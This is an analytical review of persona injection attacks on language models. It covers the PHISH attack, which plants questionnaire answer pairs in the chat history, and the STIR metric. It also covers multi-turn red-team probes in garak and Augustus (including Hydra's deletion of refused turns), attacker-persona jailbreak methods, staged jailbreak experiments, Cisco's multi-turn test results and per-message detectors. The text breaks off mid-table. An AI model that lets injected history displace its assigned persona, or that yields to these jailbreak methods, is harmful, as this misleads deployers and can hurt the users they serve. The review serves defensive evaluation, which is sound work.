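If a model continues the patterns in its context, an attacker could supply a pattern that contradicts its assigned persona. Sandhan and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with an attack they call PHISH, short for Persona Hijacking via Implicit Steering in History. The attack's only purpose is to reverse the personality the deployer assigned, and it requests no forbidden content. The researchers therefore judged it mainly by how far the model's answers to personality questionnaires moved.

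### Measuring a model's personality

The Big Five traits are openness (imagination and curiosity), conscientiousness (organization and reliability), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (cooperation and empathy), and neuroticism (anxiety and irritability). A company that deploys a tutor or a support assistant would usually want it to score high on the first four and low on neuroticism.

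The questionnaires present the model with statements about itself, such as that it loves to daydream. For each statement, the model picks one of five options, from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate", and the answer is scored from 1 to 5. Statements that describe the low end of a trait are scored in reverse, so agreeing that it dislikes poetry lowers the model's openness score. The score for a trait is the average over its statements.

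Sandhan and colleagues used three questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements and comes from research on people. The Machine Personality Inventory has 120 statements, adapted for language models from a public pool. The third questionnaire is a selection from a large set of statements that researchers at Anthropic generated with a language model.

### How the attack works

In the paper's example, the system prompt describes someone friendly, assertive and cheerful, and ends with an instruction to keep this persona even if a user maliciously tries to change it. The attacker can only add text to the user's side of the history.

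In that text, the attacker pairs questionnaire-style statements about the model with answers that contradict the assigned persona. If the persona is an agreeable tutor, for example, one pair might state that the model finds fault with everything and give the answer "very accurate." The attacker never tells the model to become someone else. In the main experiment, the researchers put 100 to 150 pairs targeting all five traits in a single user message between the system prompt and the questionnaire.

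Sandhan and colleagues call these cues covert because no sentence states the new persona. But a message with more than 100 completed questionnaire items would be conspicuous in a tutoring session, and the researchers say they don't claim the attack is undetectable. Their experiments don't show whether the same cues would work if an attacker mixed them into ordinary conversation.

A user who pasted the pairs into a chat would disrupt only that chat. To disrupt other people's chats, an attacker would need to tamper with their histories.

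### The STIR score

To score an attack, Sandhan and colleagues defined the Successful Trait Influence Rate, or STIR. It measures how far the targeted traits moved in the intended direction, as a percentage of the largest possible move:

STIR = 100 × Σ max(0, dᵢ × (afterᵢ − beforeᵢ)) / (4 × number of targeted traits)

Here dᵢ is +1 if the attacker wants to raise trait i and −1 if the attacker wants to lower it. The sum covers only the targeted traits. The 4 is the distance between the lowest and highest scores, 1 and 5.

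If an attacker targets only extraversion and it falls from 4.6 to 1.4, the change in the intended direction is 3.2 out of 4 points, or 80%. If the attacker also wanted to lower agreeableness, but it rose from 4.2 to 4.5, the formula counts the rise as zero instead of subtracting it, so the score is 3.2 out of 8, or 40%.

Very different results can produce the same score. If both traits had fallen from 4.6 to 3.0, STIR would also be 40%, but the model would be neutral on both traits and would not have reversed either one. The maximum score also depends on where a trait starts. A trait that starts at 4.6 can fall by at most 3.6 points, which caps its score at 90%, and a trait that starts at 3 can't score above 50%.

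A STIR score of 80% therefore means that the targeted traits moved, on average, four fifths of the full scale. It is not the share of attempts that succeeded, although the paper sometimes describes the scores as success rates.

### Results on eight models

The researchers tested six general-purpose models and two specialized ones, MedGemma-27B for medicine and ChatHaruhi for role-play. They compared PHISH with seven other attacks, adapted to reverse a personality, and with a control that filled the context with unrelated text. Each cell in the table gives the STIR score for PHISH, followed by the best score among the other attacks.

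| Model | Big Five Inventory | Machine Personality Inventory | Anthropic statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.9 / 89.9 | 79.4 / 78.5 | 76.7 / 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.3 / 71.9 | 75.4 / 57.3 | 71.0 / 58.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82.3 / 82.2 | 74.6 / 75.0 | 84.3 / 88.3 |
| o3-mini | 76.7 / 91.3 | 67.1 / 72.5 | 73.1 / 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.6 / 92.5 | 83.5 / 81.3 | 89.4 / 91.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 / 80.6 | 68.1 / 75.0 | 52.3 / 81.9 |
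| MedGemma-27B | 70.8 / 72.1 | 66.7 / 65.3 | 69.8 / 69.0 |
| ChatHaruhi | 45.0 / 54.3 | 26.5 / 44.0 | 23.3 / 53.8 |

On most of these models, PHISH moved the questionnaire scores most of the way to the opposite extreme. The paper's claim that PHISH consistently beats the other attacks on most models is harder to support. PHISH had the best score in 10 of the 24 combinations of model and questionnaire, sometimes by a tiny margin, and led on all three questionnaires only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and ChatHaruhi, other attacks beat it on every questionnaire.

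DrAttack, which splits an instruction to adopt the new traits into parts that look harmless separately, came closest to PHISH. On the Big Five Inventory, PHISH averaged 76.2 over the eight models and DrAttack averaged 75.8. The old DAN format, rewritten to describe the opposite personality, was far less consistent across models, scoring 0 on GPT-4o and 92.5 on DeepSeek-V3 on the same questionnaire.

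PHISH works without naming the new persona, whereas the other strong attacks all describe the target personality somewhere, openly or in disguise. SLIP, one of the weaker attacks, conveys the opposite personality only through mood and metaphor. It scored below 1 on GPT-4o and never above 39 on any model. The unrelated text had even less effect, with a highest score of 7.1, so filling the context alone was not enough.

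Sandhan and colleagues suggest that Llama 4 Maverick may be worse at learning from examples in its context. They attribute ChatHaruhi's resistance to its training on fixed characters and its retrieval of text about a character before it answers. They did not test either explanation. They give no reason for the weaker result on o3-mini, but its scores of 67 to 77 show that a model trained to reason isn't protected.

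All eight models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and no independent replication on newer ones appears to have been published by early October 2026. The paper's public code repository, Jivnesh's *PHISH*, includes the stored questionnaire answers, so anyone can check the scores. According to the repository, a fresh run may give somewhat different numbers because the models' outputs vary and their versions change.

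### What the pairs need to contain

To find out which part of the pairs matters, the researchers tried to lower extraversion in four models with ten pairs at a time. The full version had statements about extraversion, answers typical of an introvert and a short reason for each answer. It produced the largest shift, about 100%. Removing the reasons did not change the size of the shift.

Changing the answers or the topic weakened the attack. When the statements still concerned extraversion but the answers were random, STIR fell to between 10% and 40%. When the statements concerned agreeableness and the answers were consistently disagreeable, extraversion moved by only 1% to 10%. Random answers to statements about agreeableness had no effect. The attack therefore depends on statements about the targeted trait and on answers that match the intended personality.

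However, this result could mean either that the pairs change the model's persona or that they only show it how to fill in a questionnaire. The attack and the test both use statements about "you" and the same lettered options. A model that had learned only to continue the answers would also need pairs with the right polarity and topic, and it might still speak to a student as patiently as before.

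The attack might also have an unfair advantage if some test statements appeared among the pairs. Sandhan and colleagues drew their pairs from a larger version of the Machine Personality Inventory, and the 120-item version is one of their three tests. They write that the attacker never sees the test items, but they don't report how many statements the larger version shares with the 120-item test.

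The scores give some indirect evidence that repeated statements were not the main cause. If they were, PHISH should have done unusually well on the Machine Personality Inventory, but it did worse there than on the Big Five Inventory for every model, with an average of 67.7 compared with 76.2. That drop of 8.5 points falls between those of DrAttack (15.7) and the DAN format (6.0), which contain no questionnaire items. Repeated statements may have helped a little, but they can't explain the high scores on the other two questionnaires unless those overlap with the pairs as well. Similar wording is harder to rule out, because questionnaires about the same five traits cover much the same things.

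### One long message and several turns

The main experiment puts all the pairs in one message, so its scores measure the effect of a planted history, not how a persona changes over a conversation. A separate test on GPT-4o came closer to measuring that change by adding five pairs per turn and targeting one trait at a time. The researchers published results for extraversion, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism. The target trait moved further with each turn and, according to the paper, could reach the opposite extreme given enough turns.

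Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the attack is stronger in multi-turn settings. But each turn also added five pairs, so the stronger effect could come from the extra turns, the extra attack text, or both. A fair comparison would use the same pairs in both conditions, for example 20 in one message and the same 20 spread over four turns. The existing results show only that more pairs have more effect and that splitting them over turns doesn't stop the attack.

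### Spillover to other traits

An attack on one trait also moved the others. When the researchers manipulated extraversion, openness moved in the same direction (correlation 0.94) and neuroticism in the opposite direction (−0.88), where 1 and −1 would be perfect correlations. So an attacker who wants only to make a tutor quieter may also make it less curious and more anxious.

The researchers compared these figures with a review of 212 studies of people, in which openness and extraversion correlate at 0.43 and extraversion and neuroticism at −0.36. All ten pairs of traits correlated in the same direction in the models as in people, and nine correlated more strongly in the models. The exception was conscientiousness and agreeableness, which correlated at 0.37 in the models and 0.43 in people.

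Sandhan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models represent the five traits as too closely linked. The comparison is loose, though, because the human figures describe how traits vary between people, while the models' figures come from an experiment that pushed one trait. If the pairs affect several traits at once, those traits will correlate strongly because they all respond to the same attack. Correlations also don't measure the size of a change, so openness could correlate almost perfectly with extraversion while changing far less.

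STIR leaves all of this out because it counts only the traits the attacker chose. An attack that reversed only extraversion would get the same score as one that also disrupted every other trait.

### Does the attack change behavior?

Deployers care more about how an AI tutor treats students than about how it answers a questionnaire. Sandhan and colleagues therefore wrote 30 to 45 scenarios set in tutoring, mental health support and customer support, each designed to bring out one trait. In one, a student suggests turning practice exercises into a mock game show, and the tutor has to decide whether to accept. Four models responded to the scenarios with and without the attack. Human raters and GPT-5 then scored each reply for the relevant trait from 1 to 5.

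The effect was much smaller than on the questionnaires, where STIR was roughly 80% for most models. Here it reached about 30% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, the two most affected models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less. A score of 30% corresponds to an average shift of 1.2 points on the five-point scale, and 80% to 3.2 points.

Some of this gap may come from the scoring. In the paper's four printed examples, GPT-5 gave the original replies only 3 or 4 points, perhaps because a sensible answer to a difficult situation is seldom extreme. A trait that starts at 4 and should fall can't score above 75%. This ceiling is well above 30%, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

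The effect was uneven across the same four examples. In a customer-support scenario, DeepSeek-V3's original response described staying courteous with a sarcastic caller. After the attack, its response described escalating the conflict, and the human rating for agreeableness fell from 5 to 2. In a tutoring scenario, Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses before and after the attack both described listening briefly to a student's story and returning to the lesson, and the human rater gave both a 3. Gemini 2.0 Flash's neuroticism score fell after an attack meant to raise it.

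The human ratings are better evidence than GPT-5's. GPT-5's instructions identified which reply came after the attack and which way the attack was meant to move the trait. The human raters saw the two replies in random order and did not know which model had written them. Overall, the human scores and GPT-5's correlated at 0.87, so the hints probably didn't create the effect, but they may have enlarged it. GPT-5 recorded a bigger change than the human rater in two of the four examples and the same change in the other two.

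Even these scenarios don't quite match real use, because the model is asked what it would do and mostly describes a plan. A stronger test would give the attacked tutor a student's actual question and have raters judge the answer without knowing whether the tutor had been attacked.

### Why questionnaire scores can mislead

Several other studies have compared what models report about themselves with what they do, but none included PHISH or any other persona attack. They tested models with their default persona or one that the researchers had assigned openly, so their findings apply to the measurement and not to the attack itself.

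*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison, though it uses "persona injection" to mean assigning a persona in a prompt, with no attacker involved. The researchers gave 12 models, including GPT-4o, an agreeable persona, then measured their questionnaire answers and their tendency to give in to the user. To test that tendency, they had each model answer a moral dilemma, then answer it again after seeing a user's conflicting opinion. Questionnaire answers clearly distinguished the models with the agreeable persona, but responses to the dilemmas did so only weakly and inconsistently across three ways of writing the prompt. Similarly, a persona with strong self-control changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in a card game.

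The problem may lie partly in the Big Five, whose traits are too general to predict particular actions well even in people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore added a questionnaire about the specific behavior under test, such as how the model intended to play the card game. They tested 11 models on four tasks. When a model answered the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation, its answers correlated with its behavior at 0.22 for risk-taking, 0.47 for giving in to others and 0.67 for honesty about confidence. On the fourth task, implicit bias, the relation was negative, as the researchers had expected. The strongest Big Five correlations on the first three tasks were only 0.06 to 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

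Most of the models lost this link when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. The correlation for giving in to others fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the earlier answers had been steering the behavior, because models tend to adopt a policy that they have just been asked to evaluate. PHISH leaves its statements and answers in the conversation, so they might influence later replies there. That would be enough for an attacker, even if the pairs are not evidence of the model's lasting dispositions.

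*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence about why questionnaires give such tidy results. It compared questionnaire profiles of eight open models with the probabilities the models assigned to various replies to real user queries. Earlier research had linked each reply to particular traits by asking people which replies resembled their own thinking. A long and a short Big Five questionnaire ranked a model's traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77, but their correlations with the ranking from the replies were only 0.26 and 0.11.

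Song and colleagues found that the wording of questionnaire items makes the trait easy to recognize. When they rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, the models answered less consistently. This supports the more modest reading of PHISH, because a model that recognizes an item about agreeableness can easily match it to the disagreeable answers in its context, whereas a student's question about fractions contains no such cue.

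Borrowed human categories do not seem to be the whole explanation, either. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about chatbot behaviors, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. The 25 models answered consistently, but their answers correlated on average only 0.09 with human ratings of their actual replies. On one factor, how fully a model engages with the user, the self-descriptions agreed better with language models' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). The difference is statistically fragile, but it is a reason to check a language model's ratings against human ones, as Sandhan and colleagues did.

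These studies mean that a STIR score of 80% on a questionnaire is evidence of a changed self-description, but not necessarily of changed behavior. The scenario results are more relevant to the effect on users, and they point to a smaller change that varies considerably between models. They don't rule out a larger effect, because card games and moral dilemmas measure choices, while a deployed persona consists largely of tone, which can change drastically, as the DeepSeek-V3 example shows.

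The attack had little effect on the models' abilities. Sandhan and colleagues tested four models on samples from two sets of mathematics problems and one of common-sense questions, and accuracy fell by 1 to 6 percentage points. A school that monitored only its AI tutor's accuracy would probably not notice a harmful change in the tutor's personality.

### Three defenses in the prompt

Sandhan and colleagues tested three defenses against PHISH, using an increasing number of attack pairs. All three defenses change the text that the model reads.

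The first defense used the attacker's own method to reinforce the assigned persona, placing five question-and-answer pairs typical of an extravert before the questionnaire. This slowed the attack but didn't stop it, because the attacker could keep adding pairs while the defense stayed at five. Matching a long attack pair for pair would take up too much of the context to be practical.

The most effective defense placed a warning before the user's message that some inputs might try to alter the model's persona, and a reminder after it to uphold the model's core values. The model resisted the attack at first, but the protection collapsed once the number of pairs passed a threshold. This fits the main results, where the attack succeeded even though the example system prompt already contained a similar warning. Adding a warning leaves all the contrary examples in place.

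The third defense paraphrases the attacker's text before the model reads it. This can disrupt attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, but PHISH depends on the topic of each statement and the direction of its answer, which a faithful paraphrase keeps. The results were erratic. Some paraphrases happened to strengthen the original persona, while others preserved the attack and the defense failed completely.

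None of the three is a detector, so they have no recall or false-positive rate. Sandhan and colleagues report no tests of side effects on harmless conversations. A warning strong enough to block PHISH might also stop a tutor from adapting when a sincere student asks it to skip the compliments.

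## How red-team probes test for persona injection, and what they found in 2026

The PHISH experiments measured one attack on eight models. A deployer who wants to know whether its own chatbot would lose its persona needs a test it can run on any model and repeat after every update. Red-team probes are such tests, and several free tools include probes that hold a whole conversation with the target model. Most of these probes check whether the model produces forbidden content, though, and don't measure whether its persona changes.

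### The parts of a multi-turn probe

A multi-turn probe needs a goal, a sequence of messages that pursue it, a record of the conversation, a rule for when to stop, and a detector that scores the replies. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*, part of the guide to its testing tool PyRIT, describes two ways to produce the messages. The tester can write them all in advance, or a second language model can write each one after reading the target's last reply.

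A script gives every target the same text, which makes models easy to compare, but it can't adjust if the target refuses or changes the subject. An attacker model adapts as a person would, but it writes a different conversation every time, so one target may score worse than another only because the attacker happened to do better against it.

The GOAT probe (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) in garak, an open-source scanner from Nvidia, uses an attacker model. By default, it picks five goals at random from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and spends up to five messages on each. Before each message, the attacker model describes the target's last reply, how it relates to the goal and what strategy to try next. To hide this reasoning from the target, the probe keeps a full history for the attacker and a separate one for the target with only the messages and the target's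 replies.

After each reply, another language model checks whether the target has complied, and if so, the conversation ends early. A separate detector then scores the result. The documentation recommends using different models as attacker, target and detector, because a model used in more than one of these roles may miss real failures.

The stopping rule can affect the score. The probe can sample several replies to each message and follow each as a separate branch. Normally it stops as soon as one branch succeeds. In another mode, it runs until every branch has ended and scores only the final turn, so an earlier success in just one branch never reaches the detector.

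A second multi-turn probe in garak, Foot in the Door, moves from safe requests to harmful ones over up to ten calls. Its detector checks for refusals instead of jailbreaks, so a vague reply that neither refuses nor helps could count as a successful attack. The reference pages mark both probes as inactive, so a default scan probably skips them.

*Augustus* (2026), a free scanner from the security company Praetorian, has a similar design. An attacker model writes the messages, and a judge scores the target's progress toward the goal from 0 to 1. The conversation ends when the score reaches 0.8 or after a set number of turns, usually ten. The documentation suggests lowering the threshold to 0.6 or 0.7 if users see high scores but no successes. That would raise the attack success rate without any change in the target, so a rate from this tool is hard to interpret without its threshold.

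Most of the multi-turn strategies in Augustus respond to a refusal by rephrasing the message, up to ten times per turn. One strategy, Hydra, deletes the refused turn from the history before trying something else, so the target's context no longer includes the failed attempt. A transcript of ten turns without a refusal may therefore omit many refusals that occurred. Hydra's deletions also require control over the conversation history, which an ordinary user of a chat service may not have, and Augustus has a setting that turns them off for such services. Praetorian's *Augustus v0.0.9* (2026), which announced these strategies, describes several of them as effective but gives no success rates.

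### Neither tool appears to have a dedicated probe

Both tools include DAN probes, which use a single message. Both also include GOAT, whose attacker model has seven techniques available. One of these is persona modification, in which the attacker assigns the target a character. But the attacker model switches between techniques during a run and, in Augustus, can combine several in one message, so a successful run doesn't show that the persona was responsible.

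In the package list for Augustus 0.14.8 (July 2026), no probe name refers to persona injection and no detector name refers to persona change. The closest are the probes and detectors for DAN. garak's README lists no closer probe, but garak may have one, because the list is incomplete and also omits GOAT and Foot in the Door.

A tester could build a persona probe by adapting garak's GOAT probe, which accepts custom goals, techniques and judge instructions. To test the mathematics tutor from the earlier examples, the goal could be to make it belittle a student, the only technique could be persona modification, and the judge could check for contempt. The tester would also have to replace the final detector, which looks for jailbreaks and would probably pass a contemptuous reply. The new detector should not require a new record format, because garak stores each detector's scores for an attempt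 in a separate list.

### The tester's persona is not the target's

Several 2026 methods use the word "persona" for the character the attacker plays. The Mischievous User strategy in Augustus, for example, has the attacker model behave like an innocent, curious person who drifts toward forbidden topics. The target's own persona need not change, just as it need not when a user poses as an administrator.

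Morasso, Halimi and colleagues gave attackers personas to find a wider range of attacks (*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)*, 2026). They started from an existing method, Tree of Attacks (TAP). In each round, an attacker model writes three variations of each surviving prompt, a filter removes any that stray from the goal, and a judge scores the target's replies from 0 to 10. The ten best prompts survive to the next round. The search ends when a reply scores 10 or after ten rounds.

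PCAP runs six of these searches in parallel. Each has its own attacker persona, with an age, education, life story and expertise. A language model rewrites the goal to suit that persona, and the attacker receives descriptions of two tactics to try. All the searches stop when one succeeds.

The test used 50 harmful requests against gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with three runs per condition. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, the average attack success rate rose from 57.7% for TAP to 97.3% for PCAP. With Granite 3.3 8B, a smaller attacker, it rose from 88.7% to 98.7%. PCAP needed 1.6 to 4.5 times as many queries to the target as TAP, depending on the attacker.

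Some of the improvement may come from running more searches. If every TAP search with Llama had an independent 57.7% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed more than 99% of the time. The real figure would be lower because repeated searches tend to fail on the same hard requests. Morasso and colleagues tested the personas and tactics separately and found that both helped, and that combining them worked best. A comparison with six plain searches would show how much the personas themselves contributed.

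The judge was also the same model as the target, which garak's documentation advises against. On a sample of replies, the judge's chance-corrected agreement with one human rater was 0.65.

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to single prompts. Its program takes a harmful request and has GPT-4o rewrite it as a particular person might. The personas are either experts in testing AI, such as a political strategist, or ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. The program can also invent a persona to suit the request, keeping it only if a language model rates it at least as suitable as the current one. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to 150 requests. They report higher success rates than an existing method without personas, although the gain varied with the persona and how the program used it.

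The researchers also watched 11 practitioners write personas for a version of the tool with a user interface. Those who wrote in the first person were more reluctant to escalate toward harmful content, so a tester's persona can influence the tester as well as the target.

Neither study measured whether the target's persona changed. One attack can involve both kinds of persona, since PCAP's tactics include role-play and an attacker posing as a novelist could ask the target to play a villain. But a high success rate for PCAP is evidence that varied attackers find more weaknesses and doesn't show that models readily give up their assigned personas.

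### The comparisons a persona probe needs

An attack's success rate alone doesn't show why it worked. To find out, a tester would run the full attack alongside versions that each leave out part of it. For example, an attack might try to make an AI tutor write out a student's homework, which its system prompt forbids, by getting it to adopt the persona of a bored older cousin.

| Version | What the tutor receives | What it helps to measure |
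|---|---|---|
| Full attack | The cousin persona over several turns, then the request | The combined effect |
| No persona | The request alone | How often the tutor complies anyway |
| Ordinary conversation | Equally many turns of normal lessons, then the request | The effect of a long conversation |
| One message | All the text of the full attack at once | The effect of spreading it over turns |
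| Harmless role-play | A friendly pirate persona over several turns, then the request | The effect of role-play in general |

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the tutor complies in 5% of runs with the request alone, 8% after ordinary lessons, 20% with the persona text and request in one message, and 35% under the full attack. The persona text adds 15 percentage points to the request alone, and spreading it over several turns adds another 15. Conversation length alone adds only 3. A tester who ran only the full attack would see the 35% but couldn't separate these effects.

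The request-alone version is easy to overlook, but it matters because a model may answer many supposedly forbidden questions without any jailbreak, as the tests of DAN prompts showed.

The one-message version removes the tutor's replies as well as the breaks between messages, so either change could explain a different result. In the Crescendo experiment on LLaMA-2, much of the effect seemed to come from the model's earlier text. To check whether the tutor's replies matter in the same way, a tester could add a version that keeps the messages separate but replaces those replies with neutral ones.

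An attacker model creates another difficulty, since its messages don't exist until the conversation has taken place. The tester can record each conversation and then send all the attacker's messages together. The tester should include failed conversations, because some of the successful ones succeeded by luck. Replaying only those that succeeded would probably give a lower success rate even if spreading the messages over several turns had no effect.

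Test designs also have to include harmless role-play, since a probe made up entirely of attacks can't measure a detector's false-positive rate. For example, a child may reasonably ask a tutor to explain fractions as a pirate, and a good tutor might agree. If that conversation ends with an ordinary question instead of the forbidden request, any alarm from the detector is a false positive. A deployer also needs to know whether a defense stops the tutor from playing along.

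Because a model's replies vary, each version needs repeated runs. By default, garak generates ten replies to each prompt, according to its README, and reports the share that failed. If an attack succeeds in 10% of runs, a single run will usually miss the weakness, while ten independent runs have about a 65% chance of finding it. A report could accurately give the attack's success rate as either 10% or 65%, so it has to state whether it counts successful runs or goals achieved in at least one run.

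Finally, the probe should score the persona and the forbidden output separately. The tutor might write out the homework without changing persona, or become the bored cousin and still refuse. A detector that checks only for completed homework would count the first case as a successful injection and the second as a failed one, although only the second is a persona injection. The persona score should also make the earlier distinction between a return to the model's default persona and a move to the attacker's.

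### One attack delivered in one to four messages

*Persona Attack* (Park, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared different arrangements for delivering the parts of a jailbreak. The parts were a harmful question and three setup instructions, including one to simulate another language model. The test put 60 questions to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, in six categories such as fraud, privacy and illegal activity.

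The researchers used two criteria. The looser one counts any reply that doesn't refuse. The stricter one also requires the reply to follow all the setup instructions, so it excludes an answer that blanks out the key details.

| Messages | Question in a message of its own? | Did not refuse (of 60) | Met the stricter criterion (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Yes | 57 | 53 |
| Four, in a different order | Yes | 57 | 54 |
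| Three | Yes | 57 | 54 |
| Three | No | 50 | 47 |
| Two, without one instruction | Yes | 54 | 49 |
| Two | No | 50 | 40 |
| One | No | 44 | 38 |

The fairest comparison is between the first and last rows, which have the same text in the same order. Splitting the text into four messages raised the number of successes from 44 to 57. (Elsewhere the paper gives 75% for the single message, which would be 45 successes.) The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 34 if the attempts were independent. It is probably not due to chance, although the paper appears to count only one attempt per question and arrangement.

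In the other rows, whether the question had its own message predicts success better than the number of messages does. Between 54 and 57 attempts succeeded when the question had its own message, compared with 44 to 50 when it shared one with an instruction. Three messages worked as well as four in one arrangement and no better than two in another. Park and colleagues attribute the effect to instructions that accumulate in the model's memory. The pattern could also mean that the model refuses more readily when the question and a suspicious instruction appear together. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations, and the order of the pieces changes between some of the rows.

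On Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the effect of staging depended on how the software stored the conversation. One message succeeded for 20% of the questions. Four messages succeeded for 35% when a software library managed the history, but for only 5% when the researchers pasted the earlier exchanges in front of each new message. By the stricter criterion, four messages with the library succeeded for 20% of the questions, only slightly more than the 18.3% for one message.

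Park and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Llama's training against another attack, which fills the context with examples of harmful answers, made it less susceptible to the pasted exchanges. Role labels might be another reason. If the earlier exchanges arrived as text inside a user message, the model would not have received its own replies under a genuine assistant label. A probe should therefore send the history in the same format as the application it is meant to represent.

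Both criteria in the comparison concern the answer, so the results don't show whether the model ever took on the other model's persona. The comparison also has no row for the questions asked without any setup. With four messages, the attack succeeded on every question about fraud or unlicensed professional work, but GPT-4o might have answered some of them anyway. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are useful mainly as evidence that staging can matter and that its effect depends on details of the setup.

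### Cisco's tests of 15 models

The networking and security company Cisco ran a larger test on newer models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports results for 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn test consisted of 1,456 conversations (about 97 per model) containing 6,986 attacks (about 466 per model). The multi-turn success rate is the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's objective.

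The table shows the results for five of the models, one of them in two configurations. The last two columns give approximate 95% margins of error for the multi-turn rate, in percentage points, calculated from the average number of attacks or conversations per model.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Margin, 466 attacks | Margin, 97 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | ±3.9 | ±8.6 |
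| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% to 3.6% | 16.2% | ±3.3 | ±7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | ±4.0 | ±8.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | ±2.9 | ±6.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | ±4.5 | ±9.9 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | ±4.2 | ±9.2 |

The single-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is the range for all the Claude models in the test. The single-turn figure for Nova Micro is calculated from its multi-turn rate and the reported gap between its single-turn and multi-turn rates.

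The smaller margin is correct if the attacks within a conversation succeed or fail independently, and the larger one is correct if they all have the same result. Independence is unlikely, because after one attack succeeds, later ones in the same conversation may be more likely to succeed. The correct margin is probably between the two.

GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate is 8.5 points higher than that of Claude Opus 4.6. The margin of error for that difference is about 5 points if the attacks were independent and about 11 if only the conversations were, so the ranking of these two models is uncertain. The large differences hold under either assumption. For instance, Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was 44.8 points lower with its reasoning mode on, under otherwise identical testing.

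The difference between a model's single-turn and multi-turn rates is harder to interpret. Conley and Chang conclude that a low single-turn rate doesn't guarantee a low multi-turn one, and the results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 support this. But they don't report that both tests used the same requests, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of extra turns. Cisco also chose many of the single-turn prompts because they were known to work well. Nova Micro might be unusually weak against those prompts, which would explain its high single-turn rate without implying that conversation makes it safer.

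Cisco divided the multi-turn attacks into five main strategies. Role-play and persona adoption had the highest success rate across all the models, at 29.9%, and Crescendo-style escalation had the lowest, at 20.0%. If the attacks were independent and split roughly equally among the strategies, each rate has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the difference of almost 10 points is probably real for this set of attacks.

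Attack success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Within every strategy, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models were between 79.5 and 89.3 percentage points apart, so the average of 29.9% describes hardly any of the models. Measuring one strategy reliably on one model would take more data. If the attacks were split evenly, each combination had about 93, which gives a margin of error of at least 9 points at a success rate of 30%.

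The result is also weaker evidence about persona injection than the category's name implies. Conley and Chang write that attackers adopt personas, but also that some strategies change the role the model perceives itself to have. The category may therefore mix the attacker's persona with the target's. The report's single-turn results have the same ambiguity, because the most successful technique, at 37.5%, is called "Imposter AI" but the report doesn't describe who impersonates whom.

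Cisco tested the models without a deployer's system prompt, so they had no assigned persona, such as a tutor or bank assistant, for an attack to displace. At most, the attacks replaced the developer's default persona. Cisco counted an attack as successful if it met the attacker's objective, and didn't score persona change separately. The report also includes no harmless role-play. It supports the claim that attacks involving personas still produced harmful output from many leading models in early 2026, but it doesn't show how well those models keep an assigned persona.

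Cisco sells products that defend AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable. It discloses several limits in the report, including that the researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts and did not recheck the labels that marked attacks as successful. It doesn't say how often human reviewers agreed with those labels, so the absolute rates are less certain than the margins above suggest.

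The May figures don't cover later models. Cisco keeps adding models to its public leaderboard, which can be filtered by the same five strategies, so role-play results for later models are most likely to appear there.

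## Scoring the text of each turn and adding up the scores

A deployer that has tested its model still needs to detect persona injection in live conversations. The detectors that use the least compute score the text of one message at a time. Because an attacker can spread the change of persona over several turns, these detectors also need a rule for combining the message scores into one score for the conversation.

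### How a detector scores one message

A pattern detector searches each message for listed phrases and their variants, such as wording that announces a new operating mode. It runs in microseconds and anyone can check why it flagged a message, so it suits firewalls that sit between an application and a model and inspect every request. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) estimates that having a language model check each request instead would add 100 to 500 milliseconds.

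A trained classifier learns from labeled examples, so it can recognize attack wording that nobody listed. It returns the probability that a message is an attack. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. It set each classifier's threshold to flag about 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. The classifiers missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the classifier and the attack. On average, they gave the missed attacks a probability of 1% or less.

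Low scores on individual messages limit what any combining rule can achieve. If every message in an attack scores 0.01, twenty of them add up to only 0.2. Biswas tested single prompts and documents, not conversations, and found that all three classifiers tended to pass planted instructions that changed the model's behavior without harmful wording, such as an instruction to reply in another language. An instruction to be a contemptuous tutor might pass for the same reason, though Biswas didn't test one.

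### Averages, sums and maximums

The obvious ways to combine scores each fail on some conversations, as these invented examples show.

| Conversation | Message scores | Average | Sum | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in one message | 0.9 once, 0.05 nine times | 0.135 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
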